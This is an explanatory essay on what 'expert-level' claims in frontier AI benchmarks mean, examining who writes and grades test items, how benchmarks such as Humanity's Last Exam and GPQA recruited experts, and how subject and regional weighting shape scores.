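# Whose expertise defines expert-level performance in frontier AI evaluations

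## What an expert-level score claims

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run their models on benchmarks to compare them, and often describe the results in terms of human ability. OpenAI credited GPT-4 with "human-level performance" on graduate exams, and Anthropic credited Claude with "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), cites both as claims that policymakers need some way to check.

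*Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduces a collection of very hard academic questions, states that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions". Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote this line as an example of benchmark builders feeding a myth about AI. That seems a little harsh, since the line covers only closed-ended questions, though people can easily drop that limit when they repeat the phrase. "Expert-level" compares a machine with a group of people, but on its own it doesn't specify which people or what kind of comparison.

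### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task. Suppose an item is a medical question with five lettered answers. A doctor writes the question, decides which answer is correct and enters it in the answer key, the list of answers that earn credit. The model receives the question and instructions, and returns a letter. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, compares the letter with the key and records a one for a match or a zero otherwise. The score is the average over all the items.

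Plenty of professional work has no single right answer. A test item that asks for a treatment plan therefore needs a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points, such as choosing the right drug or warning about interactions. The grader, who may be a person or another language model, has to judge the answer against these criteria. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union work together on AI testing, published guidance on automated grading. The network tells evaluators to check a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that automation pulls them toward testing abilities that a machine can grade easily. The guidance does not cover tests of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level, which the network treats as a separate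 kind of evaluation that needs domain expertise.

Even an automatic grader depends on its authors' habits. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took answers that the official scorer of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, had marked fully correct, and rewrote them in another valid spelling, date format or time format. Exact-match accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 36 to 92 points. A more forgiving metric fell only to 77.2%. Multiple-choice tests answered with a letter avoid this particular problem.

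Experts can write a benchmark's items, write its answer key or rubric, grade responses, or take the test themselves to provide a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test. The origin of all this material is called its provenance.

### Three claims that share a phrase

Sometimes "expert level" means only that a model answers questions that experts wrote. Such a score is good evidence of expertise only if the questions require it, so that a model can't succeed by recalling items from its training data or eliminating silly options. The answer key must also be correct, and the questions must cover the whole field, not just the part their writers know. The writers' credentials don't guarantee any of this. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), estimated how difficult each question in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark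 of hard science questions, was for 22 language models. Questions that their writers had labelled "expert" had about the same median difficulty for the models as those labelled hard for undergraduates. NIST allows that people and models may struggle with different things, or that the labels may be poor guides even for people. If no human has taken the test, nobody knows what an expert would score on it, and a specialist in one branch of chemistry might do badly on questions from another.

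A model that scores above a human baseline has met a more demanding standard, if the comparison was fair. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people and models perform the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Outscoring them would support a claim of human-level performance, but hardly one of expert-level performance.

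Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, chose a very different group for their test of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing budget as the model and the same AI coding agent to carry out their experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding, but having more experts attempt each task would tend to raise it. It also reflects what experts achieved when they had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help.

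Readers can make these adjustments only if they have details about the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method. For an "expert" baseline, developers must also give the participants' specific domain and education or professional experience.

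The remaining claim is that experts prefer the model's work to a colleague's. OpenAI's GDPval, which uses tasks from a range of occupations, supports claims of this type. The judges' preferences take the place of an answer key. A convincing result would need judges who did not know which piece came from the model, a competent colleague who had enough time, and some reason to think that a judge's preference tracks what matters to the client. A partner in a law firm might well choose the clearer of two memos without noticing that it omits the controlling case. A win rate of 50% means parity with that particular colleague, and both could be wrong.

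A model can get a high score without outperforming experts, and can outperform them with a low one. A model that scores 45% on a very hard exam may have beaten every person who took it, while one that scores 95% on an easier exam may still score below the specialists.

### Who counted as an expert

All three claims need a statement of who the experts were, which machine-learning researchers have often left out. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on the development of machine-learning systems that used terms such as "domain expert" or "human expert" in their titles. They found no explicit criteria for the experts or non-experts involved in 51 of them. They then tried to infer a definition from each study's design, but found no obvious one for 29 papers. The experts they could identify were not always highly qualified; in one paper, the "experts in biology"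 were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

Where Díaz and Smith could identify the grounds for expertise, explicit or implied, 31 cases rested on a job, 30 on education or certification and 20 on time spent working in a field, with some papers in more than one group. Three rested on official documents and one on ordinary human ability, such as picking up an object. Díaz and Smith conclude that researchers rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification. To show what this can miss, they cite a study by Patton and colleagues, who asked social work students and members of a local community to label Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though the students were formally trained and the community members had instructed them.

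The review also found that experts engaged by a project mostly supplied data or explained how something worked. There were only four cases in which they helped decide what the system should predict and how people should use it. Experts who label data without a say in those decisions are answering questions that someone else framed.

Díaz and Smith searched only titles, and only in English. Many of their papers predate large language models, and most describe how researchers built a system, with testing as one part of the work. The figure of 51 in 112 therefore doesn't estimate how often frontier benchmarks in 2026 leave their experts undefined. It does show that the field has a habit of doing so, even in papers where one might have expected better because their authors thought expertise important enough to put in the title.

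### Source population and target population

Interpreting an expert-level score requires knowing both the benchmark's source population and its target population. The source population is the people and settings its content and judgements came from, and the target population is the people and settings that somebody uses the score to make claims about. Nayeem and Rafiei, who draw the same distinction in terms of "users", give the example of a benchmark that takes its questions from professional medical examinations. Developers then cite it for systems meant for clinicians across many healthcare settings. Its documentation may describe the examinations exactly and still give no guidance on how the score applies in any of those settings.

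That pattern held across the 16 resources they audited, which were eleven text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented their sources in a form that an outsider could inspect, but none did the same for intended use or audience, which they only mentioned. Most are general-purpose resources rather than expert tests, although one of them, MedQA, draws on medical exams.

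A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Divide the items into groups, by region for example. The score is then a weighted average:

score = sum over groups of (share of items in the group × accuracy on that group)

A model's overall score depends on its accuracy on each group of items and on the share of the test that the benchmark's authors gave each group. In the following invented example, most of the benchmark's items come from its authors' home region, but a customer deploys the model mainly elsewhere.

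| Items | Model's accuracy | Share of the benchmark | Share of the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home region | 92% | 90% | 20% |
| Other regions | 62% | 10% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 89% | 68% |

The model scores 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 62 = 89% on the benchmark but 0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 62 = 68% for the customer. Both figures are correct for the same model. The 21-point difference is the change in the home region's share (70 points) multiplied by the accuracy gap (30 points), so it would disappear if the model were equally accurate everywhere.

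The weights can also reverse a ranking. A rival model that scores 85% in both groups would trail by four points on the benchmark but lead by 17 in the deployment.

The problem is worse if the developer publishes only the total score. With these shares, a total of 89% means that accuracy on home items is between about 88% and 99%, but accuracy on the other items could be anything from 0 to 100%. The customer's result could then be anywhere from roughly 20% to 98%. Branford and Kraft cite experiments in which Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi found the same effect. When a benchmark represents its subdomains unevenly, the average hides weak performance in the small ones.

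The formula assumes that the test correctly measures accuracy on the other regions' items. If the right answer differs between countries and the answer key contains only the home answer, the 62% is unreliable.

### From a score to a safety conclusion

Most people use a score to judge what a model can do, and then whether it is safe to release or rely on. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) separate these stages with an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad. "The system answers 15 of 20 problems" is a measurement. Calling the system proficient in competition algebra is an interpretation of that measurement, and crediting it with human-level mathematical reasoning is a claim that goes well beyond both. Each further stage needs an additional assumption.

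The least controversial inference from a test score is to performance on similar questions. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of similar questions. Inferring one from the other assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of the wider set. It also adds uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would describe performance only on questions like those on the test.

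Inferring a capability from accuracy requires assuming construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is said to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence for their validity. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a score can be good evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Success on olympiad problems is much stronger evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra than that it has "human-expert-level mathematical reasoning". The broader claim may still be true,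 but it needs other evidence.

The next step is to infer performance in a particular place from capability. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five things that must match between one study and the next, or need a separate argument to connect them: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. They often don't match. For example, the benchmark may have tested a bare model, while the customer bought a product that adds a search tool and a set of instructions.

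A safety conclusion also requires assumptions about who checks the output, what harm a missed error does and how many errors are tolerable. Reynolds uses a hypothetical law firm to show how sound studies can fail to support a combined conclusion. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another, lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of its invented citations. Together, these figures don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the benchmark didn't test the search for cases and the reviewers weren't checking for missing ones. If the tool overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective even though both figures are accurate.

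Regulators also rely on such chains. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score is the reassuring one, so the evaluator must assume that the test drew out the best the model could do. The International Network warns that poor technique can make a model look less capable than it is. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, chemical and biological tests often use expert performance as the mark of high competence. The choice of experts therefore directly affects the verdict, because the same model looks safer when compared with a stronger panel.

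## Who writes expert tests

A team that wants experts to write its benchmark has to find them, check that they know their subject, offer them compensation, test their work and have someone review it. Each step excludes some people, so how a team recruits helps determine whose knowledge a score reflects.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a useful case because its organizers published their instructions to reviewers as well as the questions. The organizers were the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, an American company that produces data for training and testing AI models.

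### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors affiliated with more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, but the paper mentions no degree requirement. Contributors submitted their name, institution and a detailed solution with each question. Reviewers could mark a submission "unsure" if the contributor seemed suspicious. Otherwise, the main check on expertise was the question itself. This let in self-taught specialists, whom a doctorate requirement would have excluded. Díaz and Smith found that researchers rarely look for expertise of that kind.

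The organizers offered prizes from a $500,000 fund instead of a fee, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. At most 550 questions could win money, so at least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned no prize. The fund averages about $38 for each of the roughly 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. That is poor pay for a surgeon, but co-authorship of a prominent AI paper could matter a lot to a doctoral student. Phan and colleagues don't break contributors down by career stage, so it's hard to tell how much these incentives affected who took part.

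Every question had to be in English. Reviewers gave questions in other languages a low score and asked for a translation. Meeting this requirement takes little effort for a mathematician, but it is harder for a specialist in Indonesian land law, because some of the concepts may have no settled English name.

Before a question could reach a human reviewer, several language models attempted it: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without images. All of them had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the question's writer to adjust it, for example by changing the number of options. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000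 questions went on to human review.

To get questions past this filter, contributors had to know their subject and also know, or discover by trying, where the models of 2024 went wrong in it. The filter also helps explain the benchmark's very low initial scores, such as 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge were "partially by design". These scores are not evidence that an expert would find the questions equally hard.

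The filter may also have changed the mix of countries, but the direction is unclear. If the models were less accurate on Nigerian institutions than on American ones, questions about Nigeria would have passed more often. Contributors with less free time to keep revising would have had fewer questions accepted, wherever they lived.

Human reviewers with graduate degrees then chose submissions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, and the organizers expected each review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take longer than five minutes. They mostly judged whether the question was precise, original and difficult, and whether the answer looked plausible. At four minutes each, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes about 870 hours, so it's understandable that the organizers didn't ask for more. In the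 second round, the organizers and the most thorough reviewers picked the questions to include.

Reviewers had instructions to insist on a date in questions about law, such as "as of 2024", but no similar instruction about naming the country whose law applied. A careful reviewer could still have asked for the country, because answers had to be unambiguous.

The most thorough checks all took place in the United States. The organizers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. Experts from leading American research universities also audited two samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could reply. The organizers' final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. American auditors are probably as good as any at checking organic chemistry, but they are at more of a disadvantage with "local customs", which the submission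 rules list as a suitable topic, and with questions that draw on a contributor's own unpublished experiments. For those questions, the answer key may rest largely on the contributor's word.

### Contractors and paid participants

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reports that the team behind GPQA, the set of hard science questions from which GPQA-Diamond comes, hired its writers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The team considered candidates' ratings on the platform and reported that the writers had doctorates. A doctorate is easier to verify than expertise in general, but as a criterion it excludes people who learned a field by practising it. Hiring through Upwork also limits the pool to people who look for freelance work there.

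The GPQA paper "make[s] no claim that GPQA is a representative sample" of the questions that come up in scientific practice, and it notes that its question writers tended to refer to scientists as "he". GPQA was built for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they can't easily check. Those experiments needed questions that experts could answer but outsiders couldn't solve with a web search. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) points out that representing science was never the purpose. AI developers have since put the benchmark to a different use, citing it when they announce models. In the paper's popularity ranking, compiled from model announcements in 2025, GPQA-Diamond came second overall and first among Western developers.

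M2-Verify, another benchmark, recruited 92 US residents as "domain experts" through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, at about $14 an hour. Some may have known their fields very well, but few practising specialists in the US would work for that rate, and someone who saw only the words "domain experts" would probably picture a different group.

XpertBench drew about 61% of its contributors from China's elite universities, which shows that an expert benchmark need not have Western authors. This proportion is more informative than a list of countries. A hospital in Manchester would have reason to ask how well XpertBench fits its practice, just as a hospital in Chengdu would with an American benchmark.

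SciPredict reports the countries where the people in its human baseline, whose performance the model had to match, lived or worked. Readers would need separate information about the people who wrote the items, since the two groups can be quite different.

The paper for BioASQ-QA, a biomedical benchmark in the sample that Kraft and colleagues studied, describes more fully who wrote the test. Domain experts wrote all of it, and the paper reports that they held posts at European universities, hospitals and research institutes. It also lists their research areas, such as psychiatry and cardiovascular endocrinology. With these details, a reader can at least ask whether a cardiovascular endocrinologist in Europe is the right person to write a question on, say, tropical medicine.

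### What a count of countries leaves out

The number of countries contributors come from is a poor measure of how widely a benchmark's questions were sourced. Suppose a benchmark has 2,500 questions by people in 50 countries. Each country could have supplied 50 questions, or 2% of the total. Or one country could have supplied 2,451 and the other 49 one each, in which case 98% of the score would depend on one country's contributors. Calculating a weighted average of the sort described earlier requires each group's share of the questions, not just the number of groups.

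Phan and colleagues give no breakdown of questions by country for *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organizers could probably produce one, since they asked for an institution with every submission. Outsiders can't reconstruct it from the list of contributors, which ranks people by number of accepted questions but omits the numbers. Many contributors also chose to remain anonymous, and four of the first five people listed appear as "Independent Researcher", which doesn't indicate a country.

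Even a full breakdown by institution could mislead, because affiliation is not nationality. Suppose a cardiologist who trained in Brazil and works in Boston writes a question about Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. A tally by institution would count the question as American, while a tally by training or subject matter would count it as Brazilian or Latin American. The subject matter and the standard of care behind the answer are probably more useful than the author's employer for predicting how a model will perform in a Brazilian clinic.

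How much the choice of authors matters depends on the field. Mathematics makes up about two-fifths of *Humanity's Last Exam*, and a proof that is correct in one country is correct everywhere. The choice of authors can affect which branches of mathematics appear, but it shouldn't affect the answers. In law, medicine and education, the correct answer can vary from place to place.

### What benchmark papers disclose

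Many popular benchmarks disclose much less about their authors. Kraft and colleagues examined the papers behind 30 benchmarks for question answering and reading comprehension. In September 2024, they selected the 20 most cited benchmarks that still had active leaderboards, then added the ten others that appeared most often in reports on 40 prominent language models. Kraft and one of 12 outside annotators independently coded each paper. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

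Half of the papers gave no criteria for choosing annotators, the people who write, label or check items. Only four mentioned expertise in the subject. StrategyQA described its own authors as expert annotators, and OpenBookQA referred to an "in-house expert" without further explanation. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them. Four papers said where their annotators came from or were recruited, in each case the United States, Canada or North America in general.

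GPQA's paper was one of only two benchmark papers that addressed all four topics on the researchers' checklist: language, recruitment criteria, demographics and social bias. But it wasn't among the four that named a country, so readers can't tell where its experts came from.

The papers' own authors were also clustered by institution. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, also in Seattle, co-wrote eight.

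Kraft and colleagues then looked for signs of this in the content of 20 datasets. They matched names of people, places and events to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and collected the locations recorded there. Most of these locations were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States accounted for 56% of named locations and the United Kingdom for 9%. In StrategyQA, the figures were 31% and 15%, with Brazil and Japan at 4% each.

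This method works much better on general-knowledge quizzes than on expert tests. It found coordinates for 1,242 entities in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark based on Wikipedia, but for only 28 in GPQA, since chemistry questions, for example, rarely mention towns. The researchers left out BioASQ-QA and the mathematics benchmark MATH because finding social bias in them would have required specialist knowledge or extensive annotation. They also couldn't test whether the benchmark authors' backgrounds caused the skew in content, because the papers disclosed too little about them. Their evidence on disclosure therefore applies to expert tests more directly than their evidence on geography does. The sample also predates *Humanity's Last Exam*, and ranking by citations favours older benchmarks.

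### Whose benchmarks developers use

Another way to study where tests come from is to look up where a benchmark paper's authors work, but they may not have written the items. GPQA hired people to write its items. *Humanity's Last Exam*, unusually, offered authorship to everyone whose question it accepted.

Baack and colleagues identified 231 benchmarks that 11 major AI developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025, and sorted the benchmarks' authors by type of employer. Of these authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. The industry share was higher for benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, and higher still for those published in 2025.

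| Benchmarks highlighted by | Authors in industry | Authors in industry (published in 2025) | Authors in academia | Authors in academia (published in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

The table groups benchmarks by the developers that used them, so it doesn't show how many authors were Western or Chinese. It also counts authors rather than items, which gives a benchmark with hundreds of authors far more weight than one with five.

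Some developers also present their models using benchmarks they at least partly created. Baack and colleagues found 36 such benchmarks, about 16% of the total. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. These tests can still be good, and a large company can afford better experts than most universities can. But the company also chooses the experts, approves the answer key and announces the result, so outsiders have more reason to ask for details of each step.

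The researchers interpret these figures as a shift from academia towards industry. That may be right, but they have only one year of announcements, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot study longer trends. Benchmarks published in 2025 could differ from older ones partly because only certain older ones are still in use. The study also leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers report many of their safety results.

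An employer's sector is also a weak guide to expertise. A chemist at a drug company and a software engineer at an AI laboratory both count as industry employees. For a chemistry benchmark, the difference between them matters more than the difference between the chemist and a chemistry professor.

A study of benchmark influence tries to measure concentration directly. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, used a public registry of 248 benchmarks, of which 134 met their criteria. They gave each benchmark an "authority" score based on how often researchers cited it and how many stars it had on GitHub, the site where programmers share code:

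authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

They split each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions, then added up each institution's shares. The scores are logarithmic, which keeps a few famous benchmarks from dominating. With no stars, for example, a benchmark with 10,000 citations scores only a third more than one with 1,000. An institution therefore gains authority mainly by contributing to many benchmarks.

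By this measure, the top three of 424 institutions held 31%, 9.4% and 8.3% of all authority, nearly half the total. The researchers also attributed 83% of the benchmarks to the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Model development was less concentrated, as the most prolific developer produced about 17% of the models in their data.

The figure for institutions doesn't fit the rest of the study, however. Cebrian and colleagues report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of all the shares. An institution with a 31% share would alone contribute 0.31², or about 0.096, yet they give the whole index for institutions as 0.042. At that level, the top three could hold at most about 35% between them.[^] Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in the table of robustness checks. A few institutions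 very likely have outsized influence, but the "nearly half" figure should be recounted before anyone relies on it.

The affiliations are uncertain too. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify where each author worked at the time, giving it only the paper's title and year. Without the right information, the model might well name a famous university. The registry also requires a public paper, code and data under an open licence, which the researchers say favours well-documented, English-first projects. A national medical college that keeps its exam questions private wouldn't appear, however good its test was. The authority score measures attention, so it can't show whose knowledge the test items contain.

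### American conventions and missing audiences

Nayeem and Rafiei avoided the problem of affiliations by examining the text of benchmarks. They searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, date formats, time formats and units of measurement that differ between American and other usage. For example, they counted "color", "April 21" and "5 miles" as American-centred, and "colour", "21 April" and "8 kilometres" as other valid forms. American-centred forms made up most of the matches in every benchmark, from 62.4% in MedQA to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

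These are percentages of matches, and many items have none. Only 7.6% of the items in TruthfulQA contained any of the forms, compared with 78% in DROP. Spelling accounts for part of the result. With spelling excluded, American-centred forms were still the majority of matches in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but they fell to 44.3% in MedQA and 22.5% in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

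MedQA shows that such conventions are weak evidence of a test's origin. Its English questions come from preparation material for the American medical licensing exam, yet by the overall count it looks like the least American of the 11, probably because American doctors use metric units for doses and laboratory results. Writing "7 pm" is not a reliable sign of American origin either, since people in many countries do it. Nayeem and Rafiei say that their labels describe conventions, not the writers' nationality.

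A question written in American spelling can still be valid in other countries. The color of a precipitate is the same in Leeds as in Chicago, but the right drug to prescribe first may differ, even if the question uses British spelling throughout. Counting such conventions would not reveal which answers vary by country.

Conventions can affect a score when the grader compares text. The DROP experiment described earlier is a very small example. It used 12 pairs of answers from 11 questions, six with altered spelling and six with altered dates. Under DROP's more forgiving metric, the altered dates kept full credit, but the altered spellings lost 45.7 points on average. The researchers rewrote reference answers themselves and didn't test a language model, so the experiment shows that the scorer can reject a valid answer, but not how often a model loses marks this way. In a similar test on TruthfulQA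 with 33 pairs, two of the benchmark's standard measures marked 97% of the answers correct both before and after the changes.

Their audit of documentation is more relevant to expert tests. Two annotators checked whether each resource documented several topics in a form that outsiders can inspect, such as a data field or a written rule. All 16 resources did so for their sources, but none did for their target users. Nine included some information about their annotators, but none in a form that outsiders can inspect.

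The standard is easier to meet for sources than for target users. A team that takes text from Wikipedia can say so and link to the articles, but it's less clear what an inspectable statement about an audience would look like. So the result shows that benchmark authors left users without a way to check whether the test suited them, but not that they never thought about their audience.

Benchmark authors could fairly easily add a field to each question in an expert test that names the country, legal system or clinical guideline behind the answer, and leave it blank where the answer is the same everywhere. A hospital or law firm could then select the questions that apply to its own work and calculate a separate score for them.

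## Which subjects and occupations are tested

A benchmark's organizers start to define expertise before they recruit anyone, when they choose the subjects and the answer format. If they plan a chemistry section, they look for chemists. If their grader can only handle a number or a short phrase, they need questions with answers of that kind, which suits some specialists much better than others. A family court judge may be as skilled as any chemist but have little to contribute to such a test.

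### Short answers and the fields that suit them

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues required short answers that specialists in the field would accept and a grader could easily verify. They banned open-ended questions and "subjective interpretations". Reviewers had to reject any question about what is ethical. They also had to treat prompts such as "Explain why" as usually bad, because the organizers couldn't grade the replies properly.

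A physicist can often follow these rules without leaving out much of their expertise, since a calculation in physics may well end in a number that any competent colleague would accept. A historian's skill lies mainly in weighing sources and defending an interpretation that other historians might reject, but the rules admit only the more technical side of the subject. One sample question quotes a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. Very few people could answer it, so it tests expertise, but answering it doesn't require the ability to interpret the psalm.

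The format also restricts mathematicians. The same list of bad prompts includes "Give a proof of", so contributors had to turn their theorems into problems with a checkable final answer. Mathematics still fits the format better than most fields, and Phan and colleagues write that they emphasized hard mathematics problems to test reasoning skills that apply in many subjects.

The required difficulty also varied by field. In the final round, the top mark was for questions at a graduate or research level, but the reviewers' guide calls this standard "less strict for Non-STEM questions", meaning those outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Those questions, and trivia, only had to be challenging and interesting. The same percentage score might therefore reflect doctoral-level knowledge in physics but only good general knowledge in film.

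### Reweighting Humanity's Last Exam

In Baack and colleagues' breakdown, mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. The effect on a model's total score depends on how its accuracy varies by subject. Phan and colleagues published scores by subject for models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows two text-only models from that set, OpenAI's o3-mini (at its high reasoning setting) and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The numbers of text-only questions come from *ReThinker* (2026), a paper about a method for scientific reasoning.

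| Subject | Share of all questions | Text-only questions | o3-mini (high) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 976 | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 222 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 224 | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 202 | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 193 | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Other | 9% | 176 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 101 | 9.0% | 5.0% |
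| Engineering | 4% | 64 | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| Total as published | 100% | 2,158 | 13.4% | 8.5% |
| Total with equal subject weights | | | 10.0% | 8.5% |

The last row is the unweighted average of the eight subject scores. For o3-mini, it is (18.6 + 10.0 + 8.4 + 15.3 + 5.2 + 6.9 + 9.0 + 6.5) / 8 = 10.0%, a quarter below the published total. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same in mathematics as in the other subjects, so its total doesn't change. The gap between the two models shrinks from 4.9 points to about 1.5.

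Weighting the subjects equally also has problems. Each engineering question counts about 15 times as much as each mathematics question, and DeepSeek-R1 leads in engineering by about five correct answers. Without engineering, o3-mini would lead by 2.8 points. The eight headings are also somewhat arbitrary, since chemistry has its own while history, law, economics and philosophy share one. Six of the eight are STEM subjects (counting medicine), so equal weights reduce the STEM share of the full exam only from 82% to 75%. A publisher or a hospital would want different weights from these.

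Scores have risen a great deal since then. *All evaluations*, a web page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%. The subject mix could still matter at that level. A model that scored 75% in mathematics and 52% in every other subject would score about 61% on the full exam, but about 55% if all subjects had equal weight.

Decent evidence suggests that the mix of subjects matters less for comparing models. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied 29 language models' answers to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty and how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Subject labels explained only 3.5%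 of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers, so a model that beats its rivals in chemistry usually beats them in history as well. In simulations with the same number of models, the method detected clearly distinct abilities when they existed, but it could have missed small ones. The real models' rankings also varied between subjects somewhat more than a single general ability would predict.

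But "expert-level" describes how good a model is, which a stable ranking doesn't show. The models could rank the same in every subject even if all of them did much worse in one. Multiple-choice questions also make up only 24% of the exam, and its humanities questions had already passed the rules on short answers, so they may resemble science questions more than the work of humanities scholars.

A larger share of mathematics in a test doesn't always raise models' scores. o3-mini scored lower on a test with more humanities, but in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the humanities had the highest average scores across 21 models, and mathematics, physics and chemistry had the lowest. Physics averaged 7.42 out of 10 and chemistry 7.70. However, entrance exams are far easier than *Humanity's Last Exam*, and essay graders may be more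 generous than an answer key.

The mix of subjects also makes it hard to say which human the models should match. *ReThinker* puts the average accuracy of human experts on the exam above 90%, but Phan and colleagues report no human score. The exam covers more than a hundred subjects, including chess, marine biology and classical ballet. No single expert would score near 90% on all of it, so the figure is plausible only if each person answers questions from their own specialty.

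### What "general knowledge" benchmarks contain

Baack and colleagues looked for the same imbalance in a wider group of tests, which they call "general knowledge application" benchmarks. They examined the five most popular, leaving out one that only translates another. Of the model announcements in their sample, 74.5% highlighted at least one of the five. They conclude that such benchmarks are presented as measuring knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test STEM subjects, especially mathematics.

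The share of STEM questions varies widely across five benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists entirely of chemistry, physics and biology questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* is about 82% STEM. Science and engineering make up 49% of MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, and medicine makes up 17%. The STEM share is 48% in MMLU-Pro but 33% in the older MMLU, where the humanities and social sciences together account for 44%.

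The overall STEM share depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. If all of the roughly 42,000 questions are pooled, science, technology and engineering make up 42%, compared with 19% for the humanities and social sciences and 7% for law. The pool is mostly STEM only if medicine is included. Pooling also gives almost no weight to GPQA-Diamond, which has fewer than 200 questions but is among the benchmarks developers highlight most. If each of the five benchmarks counts equally, the STEM share is about 62%. Announcements report a separate score for each benchmark, so the higher figure is probably closer to the impression readers get.

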